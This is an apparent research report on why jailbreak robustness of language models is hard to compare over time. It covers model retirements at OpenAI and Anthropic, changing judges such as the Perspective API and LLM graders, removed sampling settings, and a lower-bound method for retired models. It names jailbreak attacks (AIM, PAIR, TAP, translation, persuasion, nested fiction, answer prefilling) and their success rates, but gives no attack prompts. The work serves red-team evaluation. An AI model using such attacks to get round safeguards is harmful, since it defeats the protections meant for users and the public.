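Scores from different studies can't form a single timeline. Harmful questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded against the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 5% of the time in Chen and colleagues' study and 46.3% of the time in Liu and colleagues' study. The studies used different questions and judges, which could account for the whole difference between the 21% that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4 in March 2023 and the 28.1% that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-4o in November 2024. Those two scores therefore don't show that OpenAI's models became less safe.

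The studies' findings on progress also seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues found an overall improvement, while Liu and colleagues concluded that upgrades do not consistently make models more robust. Both could be right, because success rates can fall over several years and still rise between two particular snapshots, as they did for GPT-3.5 in January 2024. Different judges and the reuse of prompts tuned to other models could also explain part of the conflict.

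The three studies show a good deal about how newer models handle older attacks, but none shows how older models would hold up against the attacks of 2026, so that cell of the earlier grid remains empty. AIM and the three attacks that Liu and colleagues used date from 2023, and researchers had published all 11 JailMeter attacks by the end of 2024. OpenAI could have studied GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP before it released any version of GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues think it was bound to train against such attacks.

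A tester can miss large changes when an intermediate version is no longer available. Liu and colleagues found that the average success rate of the three attacks on GPT-3.5 was 77% for the first snapshot, 56% for the November snapshot and 74% for the last. If they had tested only the first and last snapshots, they would have reported almost no change. They would also have missed a dip in GPT-4, where the average was 56% for the first snapshot, 33% for the January 2024 snapshot and 50% for the last. They could find these dips only because OpenAI was still serving the intermediate snapshots when they ran the attacks.

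## Retirement of older models

OpenAI has since withdrawn eight of the ten GPT snapshots that Liu and colleagues tested, and it plans to withdraw the other two on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat any of the study's GPT tests without a special arrangement. AI companies publish retirement schedules, so testers usually get notice, though sometimes only two months.

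### Stages and notice periods

Anthropic divides a model's life into four stages, and OpenAI now uses three.

| Anthropic's term | Meaning | OpenAI's term |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The company fully supports the model | Active |
| Legacy | The model gets no more updates and may be deprecated later | None |
| Deprecated | The model still answers, but the company plans to retire it | Deprecated |
| Retired | Requests to the model fail | Shutdown |

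An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page still included the term "legacy", with the same meaning as Anthropic's, but OpenAI had dropped it by November. Legacy models are in principle the best ones to test repeatedly, because a model that gets no updates should behave the same from month to month. However, Anthropic's current list has no legacy models.

Providers sometimes close a deprecated model to new customers before shutting it down. In October 2025, Anthropic defined "deprecated" as closed to new customers. OpenAI limited the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 to existing users from 17 June 2024 and shut it down that September. It closed GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepted longer prompts, to new users almost a year before the shutdown. A researcher starting a project in those months could not test a model that existing users were still running.

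| Type of model | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants such as coding models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to give less than six months' notice of a model's retirement for safety or compliance reasons. It gave exactly six months for GPT-5 and its reasoning model o3. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that the last two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models would shut down in three months. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that this is half the promised notice and that OpenAI gave no reason.

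Anthropic now gives less notice before it retires a model. In 2025 it gave about six months' notice for each of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. In the six rounds of retirements it has announced since December 2025, it gave 60 to 62 days. That is enough time to run a jailbreak test that is already prepared, but very little time to design one.

### How long models last

The table below gives approximate lifespans for seven models. Most of the release dates for OpenAI models come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public list of release and shutdown dates. The starting dates for Claude models come from the models' names and can be slightly earlier than the release. For example, the date in Claude Opus 3's name is 29 February 2024, but the model came out in March.

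| Model | From | To | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
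| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |

Any list of retired models will tend to show shorter lives for newer models, as the table does, because a model from 2025 that has already retired cannot have lasted long. It is fairer to compare all the Claude models from each year, retired or not. The six with names dated 2024 lasted 18 months on average. Of the seven dated 2025, six have retired or have a retirement date, and their average is 13 months. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, is still active, but it would have to last about four years to bring the 2025 average up to 18 months. Claude models therefore seem to be retiring sooner.

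Thirteen months is short compared with the time jailbreak research takes. JailMeter, published in July 2026, used attacks that had all appeared by the end of 2024. A study with the same delay could not test a typical 2025 Claude model against attacks published in the month the model was released, because the model would be retired before the study was finished.

Anthropic gives tentative earliest retirement dates for its active models. Fable 5's is 9 June 2027, one year after its release, so testers probably have until then to run Franco's newer attacker against it.

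### The ten GPT versions in one study

OpenAI's lists give a shutdown date for every GPT version that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March or 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
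| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 (due) |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 (due) |

The first of these models was retired about 18 months before Liu and colleagues published the final version of their study in March 2026, so nobody could have repeated all the GPT tests even then. Seven more were retired over the next eight months. As of early December 2026, testers can compare only two of the ten versions side by side, the August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o.

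There is good evidence that the 23 October shutdown went ahead. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported four days later that OpenAI had withdrawn a group of older models, including gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo. endoflife.date marks GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as having ended on 23 October, and by 18 November OpenAI had removed the whole group from its list of upcoming shutdowns. These sources may all rely on OpenAI's own schedule. Anyone with an API account could get more direct evidence by sending each model a request and checking whether it fails.

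In August, OpenAI listed gpt-4-1106-preview both among the models it had shut down on 26 March and among those it would shut down on 23 October. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) also includes it in the October group. OpenAI may have postponed the shutdown, or it may have announced the retirement of a model that was already unavailable. The model is unavailable now in either case, but if a paper reported testing it in June 2026, OpenAI's list would not show whether that was possible.

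OpenAI has also retired the four snapshots in the 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. It shut down both GPT-3.5 versions in September 2024, one GPT-4 version in March 2026 and the other in October 2026.

### The oldest models still available

OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, along with their smaller and more expensive variants. Anthropic has already retired 20 versions of Claude.

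| Retirement | Claude models |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | All versions of Claude 1 and Claude Instant |
| July 2025 | Claude 2, Claude 2.1, Sonnet 3 |
| October 2025 | Both versions of Sonnet 3.5 |
| January 2026 | Opus 3 |
| February 2026 | Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5 |
| April 2026 | Haiku 3 |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.1 |
| November 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| January 2027 (due) | Opus 4.5 |

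The oldest Claude model that ordinary customers can still use through Anthropic's API is Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. After OpenAI retires the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in January, its oldest closed general-purpose model will be GPT-5.1, from November 2025, which is due to shut down on 1 April 2027. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), based on the companies' notices as of 26 November, confirms both companies' January dates.

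From mid-January, an outside tester with ordinary API access to these two companies will be able to test only models released within about the previous 15 months. The grid at the start compared a model from 2024 with one from 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, testers can fill in the missing cell by running current attacks on GPT-4o until 14 January. For Anthropic's, they can now fill it only by running those attacks on Opus 3, which Anthropic still offers on special terms. Cloud platforms that set their own retirement dates might keep some Claude models available longer.

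A company can also remove a model from its chat app long before removing it from the API. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with no change to the API at that time. The last API snapshots are due to be retired 11 months later. From February, testers could no longer measure how well GPT-4o resisted jailbreaks inside ChatGPT, with the app's own instructions and routing.

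### The withdrawal of Codex in 2023

Researchers had an early warning of these problems in March 2023, when OpenAI withdrew Codex, a model based on GPT-3 and trained to write code. It is unrelated to the current coding tool of the same name. OpenAI had offered the model as a free, limited beta since 2021. On a Monday, it told users that the model would stop working that Thursday. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision a major strategic misstep because it shook developers' confidence in OpenAI.

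*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an essay from that week, reports that a search found 96 computer science papers with Codex in their abstracts. This is only a rough count of the papers affected, because the search missed those that used Codex without naming it in the abstract and probably included some that mentioned Codex without running it.

In an email that a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI told customers that the newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding and that retiring Codex would let it invest more in its latest models. It recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement, which may have suited many programmers but didn't help anyone trying to repeat an experiment on Codex.

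After the complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep Codex available to researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, who argued that Codex had always been a free beta with tight usage limits, unlike OpenAI's widely available models. This is a fair defence of the short notice, and OpenAI's current policy still gives previews much less protection than other models. But researchers had built on Codex, and two of the ten GPT versions that Liu and colleagues tested were also previews.

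Researchers had to fill in a form to get the promised access, OpenAI decided who qualified, and approval lasted for an unspecified "limited period of time". OpenAI's list gives both 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024 as shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, one of the Codex models. If researchers lost access on the second date, they had gained a little over nine months.

The essay also warned that OpenAI kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months, which left almost no prospect of reproducible research on them. Researchers did lose the models, but much later than the essay predicted. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted for 40 months, and OpenAI's policy is now to give six months' notice before retiring its main models, instead of three days.

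### The case for retiring models

Developers mainly cite cost as the reason for retiring older models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each large model needs processors with its weights loaded, even when few people are using it.

*Economics of Claude 3 inference*, an outside estimate written after Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3, puts some numbers on this. It starts from a guess that the model has about a trillion parameters and would need 32 high-end chips. With a generous discount, those would cost Anthropic about $25,000 a month. At that price, keeping one set of chips running for each of the 20 retired Claude versions would cost

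20 × $25,000 × 12 = $6 million a year.

The true figure would probably be lower, because many of those models were likely smaller than Opus 3. But the same chips could serve a newer model with many more customers. The estimated profit lost by not using them that way is $120,000 to $170,000 per set, apparently per month, which is five to seven times the direct cost.

Researchers are also hard to serve because they tend to need a model at the same time, such as before a conference deadline. In the estimate's simulations, one set of chips could serve about 250 heavy users if they worked independently, but only about 25 if their working hours and interests overlapped. The simulations based every user on one person's chat history, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but overlapping demand is a real problem.

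In its 2025 and 2026 notices, OpenAI gives other reasons for retiring models, including declining use, better reliability and a simpler choice of models for developers. Both companies also describe their newer models as safer. If they are right, keeping an old model open to everyone means offering a system whose working jailbreaks are already public. That is a good reason to end public access, but a weaker reason to turn away a small number of vetted testers.

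The cost argument is also weaker for testing than for everyday use. At the 4,000 tokens per request that the outside estimate assumes for a research experiment, Franco's 15,652 attempts on each model come to about 63 million tokens. One set of chips could process that in less than three hours, which at $35 an hour would cost Anthropic about $90. Nearly all the expense comes from keeping the model ready at every moment, which jailbreak testers don't need because they can wait. A company could load an old model for one week a year, run all the approved tests in a queue, and then take it down.

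### The case for keeping them

Anthropic concedes the researchers' main point. It lists researchers' loss of access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the disadvantages of its own policy, and says in its preservation commitments that there is still a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with modern ones.

The 2023 essay on Codex explains why researchers can't substitute a similar model for a retired one. If they fail to reproduce a result on a newer model, they can't tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. In jailbreak research, for example, Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reported very different rates for plain harmful questions on the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. Anyone could have measured how much of the gap came from the questions by sending both sets to that snapshot and scoring all the answers with one judge,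 but the snapshot was retired on 23 October 2026.

Retiring a model also ends experiments that require training it further, such as the earlier control in which researchers trained older models on HarmBench. When OpenAI retires a model, it shuts down the versions that customers have trained further. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI has moved the last day for starting new training jobs through its self-service platform from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026. For the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, the control will therefore become impossible a month before the models are retired.

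### Access after retirement

There are a few ways to access retired models, but most are limited. Restoring a model's weights also restores its refusal training, but testing the old system again requires its filters, system prompts and routing, which the company has to save separately.

| Route | Who can use it | Original safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights preserved by Anthropic | Anthropic | Refusal training only, unless Anthropic also kept the rest |
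| Claude Opus 3 in the Claude app | Any paying subscriber | Refusal training; the rest unspecified |
| Claude Opus 3 on the API | People whose request Anthropic approves | Refusal training; the rest unspecified |
| OpenAI's dedicated capacity | Some developers, by agreement with OpenAI's sales team | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's researcher programme, as of 2025 | Researchers whose project Anthropic approves | Unspecified |

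Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This doesn't give outsiders access, but it means Anthropic could run today's attacks on its 2024 models and publish the results. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date. OpenAI makes no similar promise in its deprecation policy.

Opus 3 is the one retired Claude model that outsiders can readily use. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it will grant API access liberally, but it does not commit to doing the same for other models. A jailbreak tester should probably apply for API access, because the app adds Anthropic's own instructions and its usage limits are far too low for a large test.

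A test of Opus 3 today would measure weights from 2024 inside a system that Anthropic may have changed since. If those changes made it harder to jailbreak, the improvement from Opus 3 to newer models could look too small, as with any older model patched after release. Anthropic kept Opus 3 partly for its character and describes it as its most aligned model at the time of its release. If it resisted jailbreaks better than other models of 2024, using it to represent them would also understate the improvement.

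OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to pay for dedicated capacity, meaning hardware reserved for them, after a model's shutdown date. It publishes no price. For comparison, hardware suitable for Opus 3 has an estimated retail price of $120 an hour, or about $86,000 a month, which few university groups could afford. A tester who reached an agreement would need to ask which filters OpenAI would run in front of the model.

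Some users want OpenAI to give up control of old weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a campaign by people who miss GPT-4o. On 7 October, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. This would give jailbreak researchers permanent access to the weights, but it would also let anyone train the refusals out of the model, which is a serious objection to publishing a capable model's weights.

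*Economics of Claude 3 inference* proposes a compromise in which an independent non-profit holds the weights of retired models and runs them for researchers without publishing them. For the nearer term, it suggests that Anthropic let researchers sign up for Opus 3 without human review but limit them to about five requests a minute. The limit is meant for people who explore a model by chatting, but it would also be enough for many jailbreak tests. At that rate, a test of 290 prompts would take about an hour, and one as large as Franco's would take a little over two days.

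## Changes in the judges and settings used for testing

Even a tester who still has access to an old model can find a false trend if the judge has changed since the first test. Many jailbreak studies use a hosted language model or moderation service as the judge, and the provider can update, redirect or retire that too. For example, Liu and colleagues scored answers with GPT-4, and OpenAI shut down the last GPT-4 snapshots in October 2026.

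A judge can also become unavailable in the middle of a study. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, several hosted models scored Portuguese essays and then English ones. Between the two rounds, a provider restricted one judge as a "legacy" model. That judge then refused every request, so the study has no English scores from it.

### A false improvement of 12 points

Suppose a tester attacks an old model and saves 200 of its answers. The judge counts 80 of them as harmful, an attack success rate of 40%. A year later, the tester runs the same attacks on the model's successor. The first judge is no longer available, and a stricter one counts 50 of the 200 new answers as harmful, or 25%, so the successor seems to be 15 percentage points better.

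The tester then runs the stricter judge on the 200 saved answers from the old model, and it counts only 56 of them, or 28%. The apparent improvement now splits in two:

40 − 25 = (40 − 28) + (28 − 25) = 12 + 3.

The change of judge produced 12 of the 15 points. The other 3 could easily be chance with 200 answers from each model.

It would be convenient to subtract 12 points from every old score, but the size of the error depends on the model. Nguyen and colleagues write the rate that a judge reports as

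reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the share of answers that are really harmful, TPR is the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of the other answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 25% of the old model's answers are really harmful and both judges catch all of them. If the first judge wrongly flags 20% of the rest and the second flags 4%, they report 40% and 28%, as in the example. For a more resistant model, with 5% of its answers really harmful, the same two judges would report 24% and 8.8%. The gap has grown to about 15 points, because a resistant model gives more harmless answers for the first judge to get wrong.

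### The Perspective API

The clearest measured case of a changing judge comes from scoring toxic language rather than testing jailbreaks. The Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored text for toxicity since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

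*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the saved output of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark, in April 2023. The models and their texts were the same, but the share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. More models changed rank than score because a model can drop when others move past it. One Microsoft model fell two places although its score stayed at 0.096. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd, as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

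HELM had been running for only about six months. It scored each model when the model joined the benchmark, so rescoring did not change the scores of recent additions but usually lowered the older ones. Comparing the original scores over time would therefore have been biased towards showing that newer models were less toxic.

Over a longer period, the scores changed much more. Based on scores from 2020 or earlier, 21,744 of the roughly 100,000 prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset were toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the dataset in February 2023, 11,676 were. They call this a 49% reduction, but the two counts give 46%. They also rescored outputs from a recent method for making models less toxic. The method's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

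Jigsaw had good reason to keep retraining the service, since slurs and coded insults change. But it gave researchers no fixed version to request and warned that it could not announce every update. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat even the rescoring that Pozzobon and colleagues did.

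Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A researcher can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and measure how far its scores differ from those Perspective gave in its final year. The archive can't provide Perspective scores for a new model's answers.

OpenAI has already retired a similar service, its text-moderation models, which it shut down on 27 October 2025 after announcing the withdrawal in April. OpenAI lists the same last day for "text-moderation-007", "text-moderation-stable" and "text-moderation-latest", so users who chose the numbered version lost access too. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the replacement's usual name, "omni-moderation-latest", is an alias. Huang and colleagues used it to check their harmful questions for JailMeter, so someone who repeats the check may get different results.

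### Three judges for the same attacks

Replacing one kind of jailbreak judge with another can change a score by much more than the few points that Perspective's scores moved in six months. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They used three judges: the list of refusal phrases and the language model (Qwen3-30B) described earlier, and a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The table gives average attack success rates over the three models.

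| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Persuasion ranked seventh of the eight attacks when responses were judged by a list of refusal phrases, and first when they were judged by Qwen3-30B. The classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on fiction and far more lenient on translation. A tester who replaced one of these two judges with the other would need to know which attacks produced the old scores, because no single correction would work for all of them.

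These gaps don't show which judge was right, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judges against independent human labels. Some of the difference comes from how each judge handled attacks that produced several answers. The phrase list counted an attack as successful if any answer passed, while the classifier judged only one answer, picked by a separate model.

The choice of judge matters even more when a test allows many tries. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any jailbreak, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% with refusal phrases, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3-30B, while an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. With one try per request, the rate had been 0% with all three judges. A judge's errors add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and each request gets 50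 harmless answers, about 39.5% of requests will be wrongly counted as successes.

### Newer judges are not always stricter

A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the version it replaces, so readers cannot assume the direction of the error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of the same judge score a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

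The sizes of these shifts may not carry over to jailbreak tests, because they were measured on research proposals, and Zhang and Yang found that the Mistral judge still worked on computer code. But the shifts do show that newer judges are not always stricter. Upgrades do not always make a judge more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive judges in two model families and found a robust gain in accuracy from only one step, between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

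Zhang and Yang propose a check before switching judges that takes about 200 judge calls. The old and new judges both score a small set of items of known quality. If the new judge's scores are only higher or lower overall, the tester can adjust for the difference. If the new judge ranks the items differently, the tester should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If it barely distinguishes good items from bad, the tester should not use it. For jailbreaks, the 330 human-labelled answers from JailMeter could be used as this set, though they all come from one model.

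### What saved transcripts allow

A tester who saved the old model's answers can remove the effect of a new judge by rescoring them with that judge, even after the model has been retired. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish model outputs with their scores and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set each time a model is added, and rescoring all the earlier models if the control set's scores have changed.

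Rescoring works best when the tester has saved every answer. If a study kept only the answer that its own judge scored highest, a new judge can't score the others. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping each prompt and answer in order, along with the judge's version, instructions, settings and threshold. Different instructions can change a judge's scores even when its underlying model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling a changed judge from a changed system, simulates a silent change of judge by giving the same judge model a harsher scoring prompt.

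In that experiment, a content filter also stopped the hosted judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 ordinary answers. This problem could be worse for jailbreak research, because jailbreak transcripts contain much more dangerous material and a filter would be most likely to block the successful attacks. A tester who dropped the blocked answers would then report too low an attack success rate. A judge that runs on the tester's own hardware, such as the small one that Huang and colleagues trained, avoids both the provider's filter and the provider's updates.

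Rescoring old transcripts cannot show how the old model would have responded to a new attack, because transcripts from 2024 contain only answers to 2024 prompts. In the earlier grid of models and attacks, a new judge can correct the 40% recorded for the 2024 model, but the model's rate under the 2026 attacks, x, remains unknown.

Some old attacks also can't be fully rescored, because the judge's verdicts affected how they ran. PAIR, for example, stops once the judge rates an answer as a successful jailbreak. Suppose a lenient judge accepted the third answer, which ended the search, and a stricter judge now rejects it. The tester would record a failure, although the attack might have succeeded on the fourth try. Rescoring with a stricter judge can therefore make an old model look more resistant than it was.

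### Withdrawn sampling settings

Providers have also removed settings that earlier tests relied on, including temperature, top_k and top_p. Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make answers as repeatable as possible. Top_k limits the model's choice of the next token to the k most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

Anthropic removed all three settings in the API version released on 21 October 2026, and says that a request that includes any of them now returns an error. Testers can avoid this on older models by requesting an earlier API version, which rejects unusual values only on Claude 4.7 and later and on Claude Mythos Preview. A November entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the settings. The workaround may not last, since Anthropic has warned that earlier API versions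 may be unavailable to new users.

Google deprecated the same settings on 21 July 2026. Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them and that future generations will return an error. An ignored setting is worse for researchers than an error, because a paper could report a test at temperature 0 when the model ran at its default temperature. OpenRouter also ignores the settings in requests for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's API rejects them.

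A redirect can also send requests to a model that ignores one of the tester's settings. If a tester used "gemini-3.5-flash" as a judge at temperature 0, Google's redirect of that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash could have changed both the judge and its randomness without an error message.

Testers can no longer copy several earlier protocols exactly on the newest Claude and Gemini models.

| Earlier protocol | Obstacle |
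|---|---|
| One answer per prompt at temperature 0 | The API rejects or ignores the temperature |
| Many answers per prompt at a chosen temperature, such as 0.8 | The tester can't choose the temperature |
| Jailbreaks that work by varying the sampling settings | The attacker can't vary them |
| Jailbreaks that supply the start of the model's answer | Google's newer models return an error, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can too |
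| A hosted judge at temperature 0 | Its verdicts may vary more from run to run |
| Monitoring for silent updates with border inputs | The method needs a temperature close to zero |

The two rows about jailbreaks are partly good news. If an attacker can't change the sampling settings or write the start of the model's answer, attacks that rely on those options no longer work through the API, and customers of the new model are safer from them. This counts as progress when comparing the models as sold, but it isn't evidence that training made the new model more resistant, because the tester couldn't try the attacks.

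For the other protocols, the best option is to run both models at their default settings while the older one is still available. A published score for the older model at temperature 0 is a poor substitute for running it at its defaults. If the test allows many tries, the newer model could score worse only because its default settings make its answers vary more.

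## What can be concluded when an old model cannot be re-tested

Once a provider retires a model, outside testers have only the scores that somebody recorded while it was running. They can still use those scores to show that a newer model resists jailbreaks better, if they run both the old attacks and current ones on the newer model. Without further assumptions, they can't use the scores to show that the newer model is worse.

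### A lower bound on the missing score

Suppose a tester tries every attack in a set A on each of n harmful requests. Let x(i, a) be 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request i, and 0 if it doesn't. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds against model m is

S(m, A) = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₐ x(i, a).

The maximum is 1 for a request if any attack in A works on it. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) recommends this measure for attacks on image classifiers and calls it "attack bundling".

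Now let B be a larger set that contains every attack in A. If an attack in A works on a request, that attack is also in B, so the maximum over B can't be smaller than the maximum over A. This is true of every request, and adding them up gives

S(m, B) ≥ S(m, A).

A 2024 model with an attack success score of 40% against the attacks of that year would score at least 40% against a set that also included today's newer attacks, although nobody can run that test any more. The old model may be too weak to follow a complicated new jailbreak, but the simpler attacks that worked in 2024 are still in the set, so its score can't fall.

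### New scores of 25% and 55%

What follows for the new model depends on which side of 40% its own score lies.

| New model under today's attacks | Old model under today's attacks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% to 100% | The new model is more robust, by at least 15 points |
| 55% | 40% to 100% | Unknown: the new model could be 15 points less robust or 45 points more |

A tester cannot conclude from the new model's score that it is less robust than the old model against today's attacks, because those attacks might have succeeded against the old model 100% of the time. The tester can run just the 2024 attacks on the new model and may find that it does worse against them than the old model did. That result would be useful, but it would not show which model is more robust against today's attacks.

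The bound is most useful when the old model did badly. For example, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 scored 78% under the AIM jailbreak. A tester could ask a current model the same questions, using AIM and any number of newer attacks. Under the same labelling rule, a score clearly below 78% would show an improvement. The June 2023 snapshot scored only 31%, so a current model that scored 50% might be better or worse.

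The old model's true score could easily be far above the bound. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 attacks dating from 2023 to 2025 on ten models, using the same requests and judge throughout. On GPT-5.1, two attacks from late 2023, TAP and DeepInception, never succeeded, while one version of JAIL-CON, an attack from October 2025, succeeded on 94% of the requests. A tester who had only the two older attacks would have recorded 0%.

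The 25% result also holds only for the attacks in B. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that the measured robustness of image classifiers is an upper limit, because stronger attacks may exist that nobody has found. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) says that testers who use a standard set of attacks can't tell how far their results are from the worst case. An attack discovered later might work on the new model but not on the old one.

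### Conditions for using the bound

The two tests have to use the same requests. Some published request sets include questions that a model could reasonably answer, which inflates the score. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten political requests in another team's set of 160 and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. If the old test used requests like these and the new one used plainly dangerous ones, the difference in requests alone could explain a fall from 40% to 25%. If the two sets overlap and the older study published its results for each request, a tester can recompute both scores on the shared requests.

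Both tests also need the same judge, which usually means rescoring the old model's saved answers. But the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that correctly labels 80% of each system's answers. Their figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The reported success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, a 14-point gap that is almost as large as the 15-point margin in the example.

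The new test must give each old attack at least as many tries as the old test did, because fewer tries can make the new model look more resistant than it is. Extra tries can only raise the attack success rate, which makes an improvement harder to show. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of them. The team that wrote the requests had reported 31% with one try each, though with a different judge. When Nguyen and colleagues changed both the number of tries and the way one attack searched for prompts, that attack went from 32 points ahead of a rival to 50 points behind it on the model Vicuna.

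When rerunning old attacks such as PAIR, testers also have to repeat the whole search on the new model, because replaying prompts tuned to the old one would make the new model look more robust than it is.

Rebuilding an attack from its published description can also weaken it. Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks and compared their success rates with the published ones. The rebuilt attacks did 0.26 percentage points better on average, but individual results ranged from 16 points worse to 20 points better. On five attacks, the rebuilt versions averaged 86.3% when the agents could read the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. With a loss of 20 points, an attack that really succeeds 45% of the time against a new model would appear to succeed only 25% of the time.

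The old score describes the system that the provider was running on the day of the test. Suppose testers recorded a 40% attack success rate at launch, and a month later the provider silently patched the safeguards, so that all of today's attacks together would have succeeded on only 20% of requests. The 40% is still a lower bound on the success rate of today's attacks against the original system, but not against the patched one, which kept the same name until retirement. A new model that scores 25% against today's attacks is more robust than the old one was at launch, but less robust than it was in its last months.

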